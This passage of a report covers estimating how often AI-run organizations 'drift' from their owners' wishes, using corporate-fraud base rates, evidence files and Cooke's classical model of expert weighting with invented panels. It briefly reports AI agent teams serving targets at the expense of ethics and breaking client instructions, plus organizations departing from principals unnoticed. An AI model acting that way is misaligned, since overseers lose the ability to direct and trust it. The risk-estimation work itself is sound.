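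More sophisticated methods have the same problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) shows how to bound the chance that the next test will reveal a failure nobody has seen before, so that developers know when to stop testing. The basic form of the method also assumes that every test input comes independently from the same distribution.

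### How common is corporate fraud?

When an event has little history, forecasters often look for a reference class, a group of better-known cases that resemble it. Large companies are an obvious choice for AI-run organizations, because shareholders also hand control to others they cannot watch closely. Managers who deceive shareholders act in ways that those entitled to direct the company would not approve, much as a drifted organization does.

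*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many large US companies commit fraud, including those that are never caught. The share of firms committing fraud equals the share that commit fraud and get caught, divided by the probability that a fraudulent firm gets caught. Researchers can count the firms that get caught, but they normally can't observe that probability.

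The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen made it possible to estimate how much corporate misconduct normally goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large public companies in 2001, including Enron, whose accounting scandal broke that autumn. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons not to miss anything, and journalists and short sellers scrutinized them too. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large firms. They counted misconduct that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

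The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other firms. Eight measures from 1998 to 2000 showed no sign that they were, and in 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups had statistically similar rates of detected misconduct. The second is that the extra scrutiny exposed all the existing fraud among Andersen's clients. If, for example, it exposed fraud at 3% of them while ordinary scrutiny exposed fraud at 1% of other firms, ordinary scrutiny catches one fraud in three.

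The estimate from the real data was almost the same, with ordinary scrutiny catching about 33% of frauds (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large firms were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10% of large firms committing fraud, detected or not (interval 7% to 14%). The new auditors probably missed some cases, so the true share may be higher. But these are alleged frauds that the companies settled out of court, so no court established intent.

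The estimate has also changed over time. A 2014 draft of the same paper put the share caught at a quarter and the share of firms committing fraud at one in seven. Dyck and colleagues cite other researchers' estimates from surveys and statistical models, and most of the comparable ones lie between 10% and 18%.

The 10% includes frauds that began in earlier years, so it can't yet be compared with a base rate of drift. The 241 detected securities frauds in the data lasted just under two years on average (464 fraud-years in total). Dividing 10% by two suggests that about 5% of large firms start a fraud each year, or somewhat fewer if undetected frauds last longer. This matches the invented scholars' 50 per 1,000 only by coincidence.

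### From human firms to AI-run ones

Anyone who applies this 5% to AI-run organizations has to argue that the agents have incentives like those of human managers and work under similar oversight, and that their organizations fail independently of each other.

AI agents lack the main human motive for fraud. A manager who owns little of a company's stock can gain from a fraud that costs the other shareholders far more, but an AI agent has no salary or shares. It also has no career to lose and no fear of prison. Agents may still pursue a target too hard without any personal gain, as the consultancy teams in Shen and colleagues' experiments did when they served their clients' business goals at the expense of ethics. Drift can also begin in more ways than fraud because no agent has to intend it. The difference in incentives could therefore move the rate in either direction.

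Oversight probably differs more. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), by the same three economists, examined every reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection depended heavily on employees, the media and industry regulators, not just on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A company run by agents may have hardly any employees to notice that something is wrong. It does keep written messages that investigators could search, whereas human conspirators often avoid leaving such records. But in the model question, nobody routinely reads those messages, so a one-in-three chance of detection may be optimistic.

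Independence is the weakest of the three assumptions. Human firms have different managers, although fraud rises and falls with the economy, but AI-run organizations may all use the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, which makes them less useful as backups for each other. Organizations that share a model could also fail simultaneously.

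Using models from different developers may not make AI-run organizations much more independent of one another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than expected by chance. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. These results concern wrong answers and bad trades rather than drift, but they make it risky to count each organization as a separate piece of evidence.

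Organizations that share a model may drift together without drifting more often on average. If 50 in 1,000 organizations drift each year on average, about 50 might drift every year, or all 1,000 might drift together one year in 20. In the second case, 200 organizations observed in the same year amount to a single observation, and none of them would drift in 95% of years.

Most real situations will lie between those extremes. Veterinary researchers who test many animals from the same herd divide the sample size by a design effect of 1 + (b − 1)ρ, as *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains. The number of animals tested per herd is b, and ρ measures how alike animals in one herd are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 200 organization-years include 50 from each of four models. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, and the evidence is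 equivalent to about 58 independent organization-years. If ρ is 0.2, it is equivalent to fewer than 19. As a rough guide, the upper bound rises from 1.5% to about 5% in the first case and 15% in the second, even if investigators miss nothing.

Because all three assumptions are in doubt, 5% is a poor estimate of the base rate of drift. It is more useful for challenging extreme answers. An expert who expects one AI-run organization in 100,000 to drift should be able to explain why AI agents would be thousands of times more faithful than human managers.

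### The evidence file

The analyst should send every expert the same evidence file before they answer. Otherwise some of their disagreement will come from differences in what they have read. Meletis and colleagues list four things that a disease survey must fix in advance: what counts as a case, which population it covers, over what period, and the prevalence it aims to detect. The model question already specifies the first three. For the fourth, the file can show how many organization-years without a confirmed case it would take to rule out rates of 5, 50 or 200 per 1,000.

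The main item is a list of all AI-run organizations that anyone has inspected, with the period covered, the underlying model, who did the inspecting and which records they saw. From a bare total, experts could not tell that many of the organizations shared a model, or that the inspector read only the agents' own reports. The list should also include near misses, such as the rewritten protocol at Klous's company, and explain why they do not count. The analyst can add the rule-of-three bound for several detection probabilities, so that experts see how much the bound depends on the probability assumed.

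The file should also include test results and reported incidents, since Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk estimates with both. They caution that a model's behavior in the laboratory is unlikely to make anyone certain how it will behave elsewhere, so each test result should come with a description of its setting. A list of possible routes to drift can help experts think, as long as nobody treats it as complete. Traditional risk assessment assumes that engineers can specify most failures in advance, which Jackson and colleagues consider a poor fit for AI systems in open-ended environments. The fraud figures should come with their confidence intervals, definition of fraud and distinction between ongoing and new cases.

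The analyst's own estimate should stay out of the file, because experts may anchor on it. The analyst also risks counting evidence twice. Experts who have seen a record of 200 clean organization-years will already have lowered their answers, so the analyst must not update those answers on the same record. The analyst can avoid this by asking for priors before showing the record and then calculating the update. But experts who follow the news will know that nobody has confirmed a case, so it is usually more realistic to show them everything and treat their answers as already updated. The file then needs a closing date, and only evidence from after that date should change the panel's figures.

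## How the classical model scores and weights experts

Experts who have read the same evidence file will still disagree. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model to combine their answers into one prior. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace it to a 1988 paper by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs that scored experts against known data. Cooke set out the full method in a 1991 book, *Experts in Uncertainty*. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, reviewed 45 panels that had used it, on subjects from nuclear accidents to volcanoes and office rents. The model is named after classical hypothesis testing because it treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and measures how well known facts support it.

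### Rational consensus

Cooke's aim is "rational consensus", in which the parties accept a rule for combining the experts' answers before they see the result. They do not have to agree with each other or adopt the result as their own belief, but a party that later rejects it has to name a requirement of sound method that the rule violated and that nobody had mentioned before. This commitment would be useful for drift, because a company that sells AI agents would probably prefer the invented auditors' estimate of 5 per 1,000, and a company that sells monitoring tools would probably prefer the invented alignment researchers' estimate of 200.

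The rule has to meet four conditions. Outsiders must be able to check all the data and calculations. The analyst must test the experts' numbers against facts. The rule must give experts no reason to misstate their beliefs, and nobody may judge an expert before the test. Cooke and Goossens contrast this with political consensus, where each interest group supplies the same number of experts and all count equally. They also contrast it with a census, which reproduces the spread of opinion in a field, so an outlier on a panel of five might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5.

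The classical model meets the four conditions, but Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that it does not follow from them, so another rule might meet them equally well. For drift, the hardest condition to meet is the test against facts. It requires calibration questions on a subject close enough to drift for the results to matter, and the analyst must already know the answers or learn them soon. If no such questions exist, Cooke and Goossens advise giving up on rational consensus and settling for one of the other two kinds of consensus.

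### From three percentiles to a distribution

Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every calibration question and for the target question, here the base rate of drift. Suppose three members of the invented panel give these answers to the target question, in drifted organizations per 1,000:

- the auditor: 1, 5 and 60
- the organizational scholar: 10, 50 and 200
- the alignment researcher: 150, 200 and 250

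Three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. To set the ends of the two outer intervals, the analyst takes the span from the lowest to the highest percentile that any expert gave, includes the true answer if it is a calibration question, and extends the span on each side by a fixed share of its length, usually 10%. The result is called the intrinsic range. The invented answers run from 1 to 250, so extending the span by 24.9 on each side gives a range of −23.9 to 274.9. A rate cannot be negative, so the analyst cuts the range off at 0.

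The analyst then spreads each probability evenly over its interval, which adds as little as possible to what the expert said. As a side effect, an expert's distribution depends on the other experts' answers. The same auditor's mean was about 19 per 1,000 when the auditor's answers stood alone, but it is about 24 on this panel because the top 5% of the auditor's probability now stretches from 60 to 275.

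### The calibration score

If an expert's percentiles are accurate, the true answers to a long series of questions should fall in the four intervals in the shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts the shares that occurred, s, and measures how far they are from p:

I(s; p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This quantity, the relative information I(s; p), is zero if the shares match and grows as they diverge. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The test statistic is 2N × I(s; p), where N is the number of questions.

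Suppose the three invented experts answer ten calibration questions. For the scholar, one true answer falls below the 5th percentile, four between the 5th and the median, four between the median and the 95th, and one above that. The shares are (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), so

I(s; p) = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044

and the statistic is 20 × 0.0444 = 0.89. The auditor's shares are (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1), which give 2.98. The researcher's are (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), which give 15.01.

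Half the statistic is the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability of the expert's results under the shares that fit them best, divided by their probability under the shares the expert promised. It is 1.6 for the scholar, 4.4 for the auditor and about 1,800 for the researcher.

Even a perfectly accurate expert will have some excess by chance. If the expert is accurate and the questions are independent, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (the four shares must add up to 1, so only three can vary freely). The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as the observed statistic. The scholar scores 0.83, the auditor 0.39 and the researcher 0.0018. These scores are p-values, not probabilities that the expert is right. A score of 0.0018 means that an accurate expert would do this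 badly only about once in 550 such tests.

The score also does not measure distance, so a true answer just above an expert's 95th percentile counts the same as one a hundred times higher. Cooke and Goossens left distance out because it depends on the units, and an analyst cannot sensibly average errors in euros with errors in metres. Nane and Cooke (2023) have since developed another test, based on a scale-free version of a score that measures distance, and compared it with the chi-square test on 6,761 forecasts. For drift, distance seems worth checking at least informally, since an expert whose misses are all small is more useful than one who is wrong by a factor of 100.

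### The information score

A well-calibrated expert can still be unhelpful if the ranges are very wide. The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is, compared with an even spread over the whole intrinsic range. For one question it is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

where r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the range that the four intervals take up. The expert's overall score is the average over the calibration questions.

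Hanea and Nane give examples for a percentage that can lie between 0 and 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. A third expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores about 1.15, even though this range is three times as wide as the second expert's, because nearly half the probability lies between 15 and 17. The score therefore measures how concentrated the probability is, which depends on more than the width of the range.

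Experts can raise their information scores by moving their percentiles closer together, whether or not they know anything, so the model never uses this score on its own.

### Multiplying the scores

An expert's performance weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Suppose the information scores are 1.0 for the scholar, 1.5 for the auditor and 2.5 for the researcher, who gave the narrowest ranges.

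| Invented expert | True answers in the four intervals | Test statistic | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational scholar | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 58.1% |
| Auditor | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 41.5% |
| Alignment researcher | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.0018 | 2.5 | 0.0045 | 0.3% |

The most confident expert gets almost no weight. To match the scholar's weight, the researcher would need an information score of about 460. In the pre-2006 panels that Hanea and Nane examined, information scores ranged from 0.25 to 3.81. Calibration scores often differ by several orders of magnitude within a panel, so they largely determine the product of the two scores. Information scores mostly affect the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

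Low calibration scores are common among experts. Colson and Cooke analyzed 33 panels run between 2006 and March 2015 and found that more than half of the experts scored below 0.005 and about a third scored below 0.0001. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, stress that a low score shows that the expert is not used to expressing uncertainty in percentiles, which few professions teach, rather than a lack of knowledge about the subject. So an alignment researcher with a weight of 0.3% may still understand AI agents better than anyone else on the panel.

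### The cut-off

The model gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. One reason for the cut-off is to keep experts honest. Suppose a rule scored experts by the probability they had assigned to the outcome that occurred, and an expert believed that three outcomes had probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The expert would expect to score 0.38 on average by reporting those beliefs (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), but 0.5 by reporting 100% for the most likely outcome, so experts would do better by exaggerating. A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts can expect their best score only by reporting what they believe.

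Cooke proved that the product of the two scores is strictly proper in the long run, provided there is a cut-off above zero. Without one, an expert might hope to make up for poor calibration by giving extremely narrow ranges, because information scores have no upper limit. The proof applies to a large number of questions and does not guarantee that honesty is the best strategy with only ten.

The proof requires a cut-off but does not determine its value. The analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, combines the distributions of the experts who remain, and scores the combination on the same calibration questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then chooses the cut-off that gives the combination the highest product of calibration and information. On the invented panel, the three possible cut-offs keep all three experts, the scholar and auditor, or the scholar alone.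 Dropping only the researcher would raise the scholar's weight only slightly, from 58.1% to 58.3%.

In practice the cut-off often matters more. One expert received all the weight in 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, which Colson and Cooke describe, only two of nine experts kept any weight. The cut-off also cannot exclude an expert while keeping another with a lower calibration score. In a study of office rents, the best-calibrated portfolio manager would have combined well with a colleague who scored 0.02, but the analysts could not include that colleague without also including another who scored 0.15.

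People who commission these studies tend to object to giving an expert a weight of zero. Cooke and Goossens reply that the other experts have usually contributed the same knowledge. An expert with zero weight also helps to set the intrinsic range. Hanea and Nane report a study of ice sheets in which removing one such expert would have lowered the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. But Cooke and Goossens's argument is weaker for a panel of several professions, because if the only alignment researcher gets no weight, the auditor and the scholar may not know what the researcher knows. The parties should discuss this possibility before they commit to the rule, because an objection raised afterwards will look like an excuse.

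### How much a difference in scores means

The gap between 0.83 and 0.39 is nearly meaningless. An accurate expert would score 0.39 or lower about four times in ten, so the auditor's 0.39 gives no reason for doubt. Hanea and Nane construct a case in which two experts give the same 5th and 95th percentiles for ten questions and the same median for six of them. On the other four, one expert's median is exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the model counts a true answer equal to the median as falling in the interval below it. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good and not ranking experts by finer differences.

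The weights are inconsistent with this advice. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) points out that they depend on the numerical values of the scores and not only on their order. If two more true answers had fallen above the auditor's medians instead of below them, the auditor would also have scored 0.83, and the weights would be 60% for the auditor and 40% for the scholar. One of them expects 5 drifted organizations per 1,000 and the other 50, so two answers that are weak evidence of either person's skill would noticeably change the result on the target question. This is a weakness of the model when well-calibrated experts disagree.

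The researcher who scored 0.0018 gave 90% ranges that missed six of the ten true answers instead of the expected one. Colson and Cooke calculate that an accurate expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more out of ten, a 1% chance of missing four or more, and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more, so bad luck is a poor explanation for six. Ten questions are enough to reveal severe overconfidence but too few to show how severe it is. If one true answer that fell below its range and one that fell above had fallen inside, the researcher would have scored 0.10 and received 15% of the weight instead of 0.3%.

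The chi-square approximation holds for large samples, so it is also poor with only ten questions. An accurate expert should expect half a true answer in each outer interval, but the actual count must be a whole number. The scholar's 0.83 is therefore the highest possible score on ten questions, and a perfect 1 is possible only with at least 20. When Hanea and Nane simulated accurate experts, the statistic's distribution was far from chi-square with ten questions and close to it with 100, which is more questions than any panel would tolerate.

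The analyst can avoid the approximation by calculating the p-value exactly. Ten answers can fall into four intervals in 286 ways, and a computer can add up the probabilities of those at least as bad as the expert's result. The statistician Resin describes a faster algorithm for larger cases. The exact scores are 1.00 for the scholar, 0.38 for the auditor and 0.0015 for the researcher, and the weights become 63%, 36% and 0.2%. The change in method alone raises the scholar's weight by five percentage points.

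More questions would help, and Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15. But the analyst has to score everyone on the same number, because the test becomes stricter as questions are added. With 20 questions, the same shares would give the auditor a score of 0.11 instead of 0.39. The questions also have to be independent, or even a well-calibrated expert can get a very low score.

### Very small rates

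Drift may be rare, which makes the choice of scale important. An even spread of probability gives equal weight to equal differences on an ordinary scale, such as 0 to 10 and 100 to 110, and to equal ratios on a logarithmic scale, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100. Hanea and Nane advise using the logarithmic scale when answers to a question span more than four orders of magnitude, as they would if one expert's lowest percentile were 0.01 per 1,000 and another's highest were 250. They note that this rule of thumb comes from experience rather than theory.

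The invented answers to the target question run only from 1 to 250, so the rule permits an ordinary scale, but the choice of scale changes which expert gets the higher information score. On an ordinary scale, the auditor scores 1.9 and the researcher 0.67, although the auditor's 95th percentile is 60 times the 5th and the researcher's is less than twice the 5th. The auditor scores higher because 1 to 60 is a small part of a range that reaches 275. On a logarithmic scale, the auditor scores 0.24 and the researcher 2.05.

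This would directly affect the result under item weights, a variant of the model that uses each expert's information score on the question at hand instead of the average. The auditor's weight on the target question would be 72% on an ordinary scale and 20% on a logarithmic one. With the usual weights, the same distortion arises if the calibration questions concern rare events. A logarithmic scale therefore seems better for such questions even when the answers span less than four orders of magnitude. The analyst should choose the scale before seeing the answers, and Cooke and Goossens warn in their 1999 guide against making any such choice to influence the scores.

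However, a logarithmic scale cannot handle zero, and experts who think an event is very rare often give 0 as their 5th percentile. Hanea and Nane report that analysts usually add a tiny number, such as 0.00000001, if they cannot persuade the expert to reconsider. This is harmless on an ordinary scale but would be a serious mistake on a logarithmic one. If the invented auditor had answered 0, 5 and 60 and the analyst had replaced the 0 with that number, the auditor's distribution would imply a chance of more than one in four that fewer than one organization in four million drifts each year. The auditor almost certainly doesn't believe that. It is better to ask the expert whether the 5th percentile is closer to 1, 0.1 or 0.01 per 1,000.

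Very low answers cause one more problem, which the logarithmic scale does not solve. Suppose another invented expert joins the panel and answers 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per 1,000. The top 5% of this expert's probability stretches from 1 to the upper end of the intrinsic range, which the researcher's answer of 250 determines. The expert's mean is then about 7 per 1,000 on an ordinary scale and 5 on a logarithmic one, at least 50 times the median. Since the mean serves as the prior, most of this expert's prior would come from the researcher's answer. Asking for a 99th percentile too would reduce the problem. If the expert gave 5 per 1,000, the mean on an ordinary scale would fall to about 1.8. The calibration questions would also need a 99th percentile.

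### Applying the weights to the target question

In its last step, the classical model takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions for the target question. For any rate, the combined probability that the true rate is lower equals 58.1% of the scholar's probability plus 41.5% of the auditor's plus 0.3% of the researcher's. The table gives the result for the original three experts on an ordinary scale, without a cut-off, and compares it with two alternatives.

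| Invented combination, drifted organizations per 1,000 | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance weights | 1.5 | 35 | 194 | 58 |
| Equal weights | 1.8 | 60 | 242 | 101 |
| Performance weights, if the auditor and researcher had exchanged test results | 13 | 152 | 245 | 129 |

With performance weights, the prior for a single organization is 5.8%. The combined range is wider than the scholar's own because it also covers the auditor's much lower answers. On a logarithmic scale with the same weights, the mean would be 5.3% instead of 5.8%, a small difference compared with the other rows.

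The last row matters most for anyone planning a real panel. In it, every answer about drift stays the same, and only the auditor's and researcher's scores on the ten calibration questions are swapped. This swap more than doubles the prior, from 5.8% to 12.9%.

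## Choosing calibration questions for an event nobody has observed

Swapping two experts' results on ten calibration questions more than doubled the invented panel's prior, so whoever chooses the questions has a lot of influence over the answer. The classical model also assumes, as Hanea and Nane state explicitly, that experts who do well on the calibration questions will do well on the target question. Nobody can check this for drift, because the target question has no known answer. The analyst can only choose questions that make the assumption plausible and look at how well it has held elsewhere.

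### Four types of question

Hanea and Nane classify calibration questions by subject and timing. A question can be on the same subject as the target question or on an adjacent one. It can ask for a prediction, whose answer will be known soon after the panel meets, or a retrodiction, whose answer already exists but is unknown to the experts. Predictions on the same subject are the most desirable, and retrodictions on an adjacent subject are a last resort. Most panels use questions between these extremes.

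For example, if a panel meets in November to estimate what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, the analyst could ask about recent years for which the World Health Organization will publish figures in December. Retrodictions often come from confidential files, such as reports of Salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces. In another case, analysts wanted to know how a parasite would affect a species of oyster, but the combination was so new that there were no data on it. They asked instead about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

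An analyst cannot ask experts how many AI-run organizations drifted last year, because nobody knows the answer. Asking for the number of confirmed cases would not test their calibration either, because every expert who has read the evidence file knows there are none. All the calibration questions therefore have to be about adjacent subjects.

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions. Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15, assuming a full day and no more than 35 target questions, and they base this minimum on practice rather than research. They also advise using exactly the same format as the target question, which for drift means asking about rates per 1,000. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other, so skill at one task may not carry over to a similar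 one. The experts should have to work out the answer rather than remember it, and the evidence file must not reveal it.

### Candidates for a panel on drift

The questions should suit auditors, organizational scholars and alignment researchers equally well. These are some possibilities:

| Possible question | Type | Skill it tests | Distance from drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with serious deficiencies, per 1,000 inspected, in the next inspection report | Prediction | Judging how often professional work fails a check | Counts weak audits, whether or not the audited company did anything wrong |
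| Large companies, per 1,000, that correct their published accounts next quarter | Prediction | Estimating a low rate across many organizations | Includes honest errors and omits whatever nobody detects |
| Runs, per 1,000, in which a team of agents breaks a client's instruction, in a test about to be published | Prediction | Judging how teams of agents behave | Covers short runs in a setting designed to cause trouble |
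| Employees, per 1,000, who ignore a new rule in a forthcoming field study | Prediction | Judging how people in organizations respond to direction | Concerns people, who have different motives |
| Cases, per 1,000 in a regulator's unpublished files on failed organizations, in which a unit defied its board for 90 days | Retrodiction | Judging how long a departure lasts before someone stops it | Similar conduct, but only in human organizations whose failure came to light |

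Audit inspections are a convenient source of calibration questions because the reports come out regularly. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit US public companies and reports how often an auditor signed off on accounts without enough evidence. PCAOB (2026) lists three such audits among the 64 it reviewed at Deloitte in 2025. One more would have raised the rate from 4.7% to 6.3%, so luck matters in a sample this small. The model question about drift is about a long-run average, so combined figures for several firms are a better match.

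The choice of questions depends partly on when their answers will be published. The PCAOB's inspection reports on the six largest US firms appeared on 13 August 2026 (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*), and a staff report on a broader range of firms followed in October (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). Canada's regulator published earlier in the year, on 31 March, reporting significant findings in 23% of the 120 audit files it had inspected in 2025 (CPAB, 2026). If both regulators keep to these dates, a panel that meets in February 2027 will have the Canadian answer within weeks but will wait until August for the American ones.

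Some auditors may learn the answers early. The Deloitte report is dated 21 May, almost three months before publication, and people at the firm may well have known its contents. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) reports that the regulator's acting chair had also announced that preliminary results were improving. Panel members should at least not answer questions about their own firms.

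Deficiency rates are also much higher than most of the invented panel's drift rates. They have ranged from 5% at a single large firm to 46% across all the firms the PCAOB inspected in 2023, so they are a poor test of how an expert handles rates of a few per 1,000. Restatements, which are corrections of published accounts, are useful here because the analyst can narrow the count to very large companies or very serious errors until the expected rate is low enough.

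The tests that Shen and colleagues ran would have made good questions before they published the results. To use the next such study, the analyst has to persuade its researchers to share the figures, or promise to share them later, and to keep them secret from the panel. Secrecy may be difficult if alignment researchers on the panel know the study's researchers. For organizational scholars, the Social Science Prediction Platform collects numeric forecasts of study results. It ranks forecasters by the average distance between their forecasts and the truth, once they have made at least ten forecasts with known results across five studies. These rankings don't measure how well forecasters estimate percentiles, so they cannot replace Cooke's test, but the studies could supply questions for it.

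The question about unpublished files is an adjacent retrodiction, which Hanea and Nane treat as a last resort, but it resembles the target question more than the others do because it asks about a lasting departure from what the people in charge wanted. Several questions of this kind are probably worth including, even though experts might recognize a case or look it up. When a panel works remotely, Hanea and Nane advise having a facilitator present by video while the experts answer retrodictions.

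Every expert should answer every question. Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels as an option when a subject spans several disciplines, but the three professions would then be scored on different tests. A scholar who knows little about audits can still earn a good calibration score by giving wide ranges, but those ranges lower the scholar's information score. A set dominated by audit questions would therefore favour the auditors. Five questions from each profession's field would be a reasonable start.

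### Shared surprises

Fifteen questions provide 15 separate pieces of evidence only if they are independent, and American audit results show how badly that assumption can fail. The combined deficiency rate of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021, 26% in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) notes that even KPMG, the worst of the four in 2025 at 13%, did better than any of them had in 2024.

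A hypothetical auditor predicts the 2025 rate for each of the four firms, giving 10%, 18% and 30% as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles every time. These answers look sensible given the earlier figures. The true rates were 5% for both Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG, so three of the four fell below the 5th percentile. If the true answers to six other questions all fell inside the auditor's ranges, three on each side of the median, the calibration score would be 0.06. If the analyst had instead asked only about the combined rate and replaced the other three questions with unrelated ones, whose answers fell inside the auditor's ranges on both sides of the median, the score would have been 0.68. The first score is lower because the auditor's failure to foresee one event counts as three misses.

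That event may have had little to do with audit quality. *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the regulator's leadership was replaced and its budget cut in the past year, and a more lenient inspector would lower every firm's rate at once. In Canada, where a different regulator calculates the rate, it fell only from 24% to 23%. A calibration question about Canada should therefore add some independent evidence.

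*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, by Yuri Calleo, measures the harm from such dependence. Accurate experts should score below 0.05 about 5% of the time. In Calleo's simulations with the strongest dependence, 14% of them scored that low on ten questions, 39% on 30 and 68% on 100. Adding questions made the problem worse because the test assumes the questions are independent, and the 100 questions were worth only about 13 independent ones.

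Calleo also reanalyzed 45 published panels with 453 experts. The extent of dependence between questions is unknown for most of these panels, so Calleo recalculated the scores under several assumptions. If the questions counted as only half as many independent ones, the share of experts who scored below 0.05 would fall from 75% to 53%. More than 5% of the total weight would shift between experts in 44% of the panels, though the expert with the most weight would change in only 9%. Dependence therefore explains some of the low scores, but poor calibration would still be common.

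For three of the panels, Calleo could estimate the dependence because the questions covered the same kinds of quantity in several regions and periods. The 21 questions on political violence were equivalent to about 11 independent ones, the 18 on terrorism to about 13, and the 20 on oil and economic growth to about 11. These estimates are uncertain, and the oil panel's could be anywhere from 8 to 14 depending on how the analyst models the dependence. Correcting for this dependence raised one oil expert's calibration score from 0.011 to 0.107, but nearly everyone on the political violence panel still scored very badly.

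No correction can fully solve the problem, because all the experts face the same set of true answers. If most of those answers fall below an expert's medians, the scores alone cannot show whether the expert is biased or the outcomes surprised everyone. In Calleo's simulations, correcting for dependence gave the scores their intended meaning but did not improve the combined forecasts on new questions.

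It is better to choose less closely related questions in the first place. Calleo's method gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose N questions cover several subjects, with b questions on each, and questions on different subjects are independent. If two questions on the same subject have a correlation of 0.5, an invented figure, the set is worth about

N / (1 + (b − 1) × 0.21)

independent questions. This resembles the design effect for animals from the same herd. The correlation shrinks from 0.5 to 0.21 because the calibration score records only which of four intervals each answer falls in. Fifteen questions on one subject are then worth about 4 independent ones, while five on each of three subjects are worth about 8. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give similar advice for forecasting catastrophes: choose early indicators that are strongly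 related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to each other.

### Lessons from a forecasting tournament

A single surprise is especially likely to affect many questions about AI at once, because many of the answers depend on how fast AI progresses. One example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants were a mix of experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

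Four of these concerned AI benchmarks, and progress beat expectations on all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

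The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and domain experts performed equally well overall. But an analyst who had tested them only on AI would have concluded that the domain experts were much better forecasters. The superforecasters came closer on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50.

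Calibration questions about AI progress would mostly reward panelists who expect AI to progress quickly, and those panelists could still be wrong about drift. More capable models might drift more because owners trust them with more decisions, or less because they follow instructions better. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the ethics gap between teams and single agents mostly shrank with a newer model.

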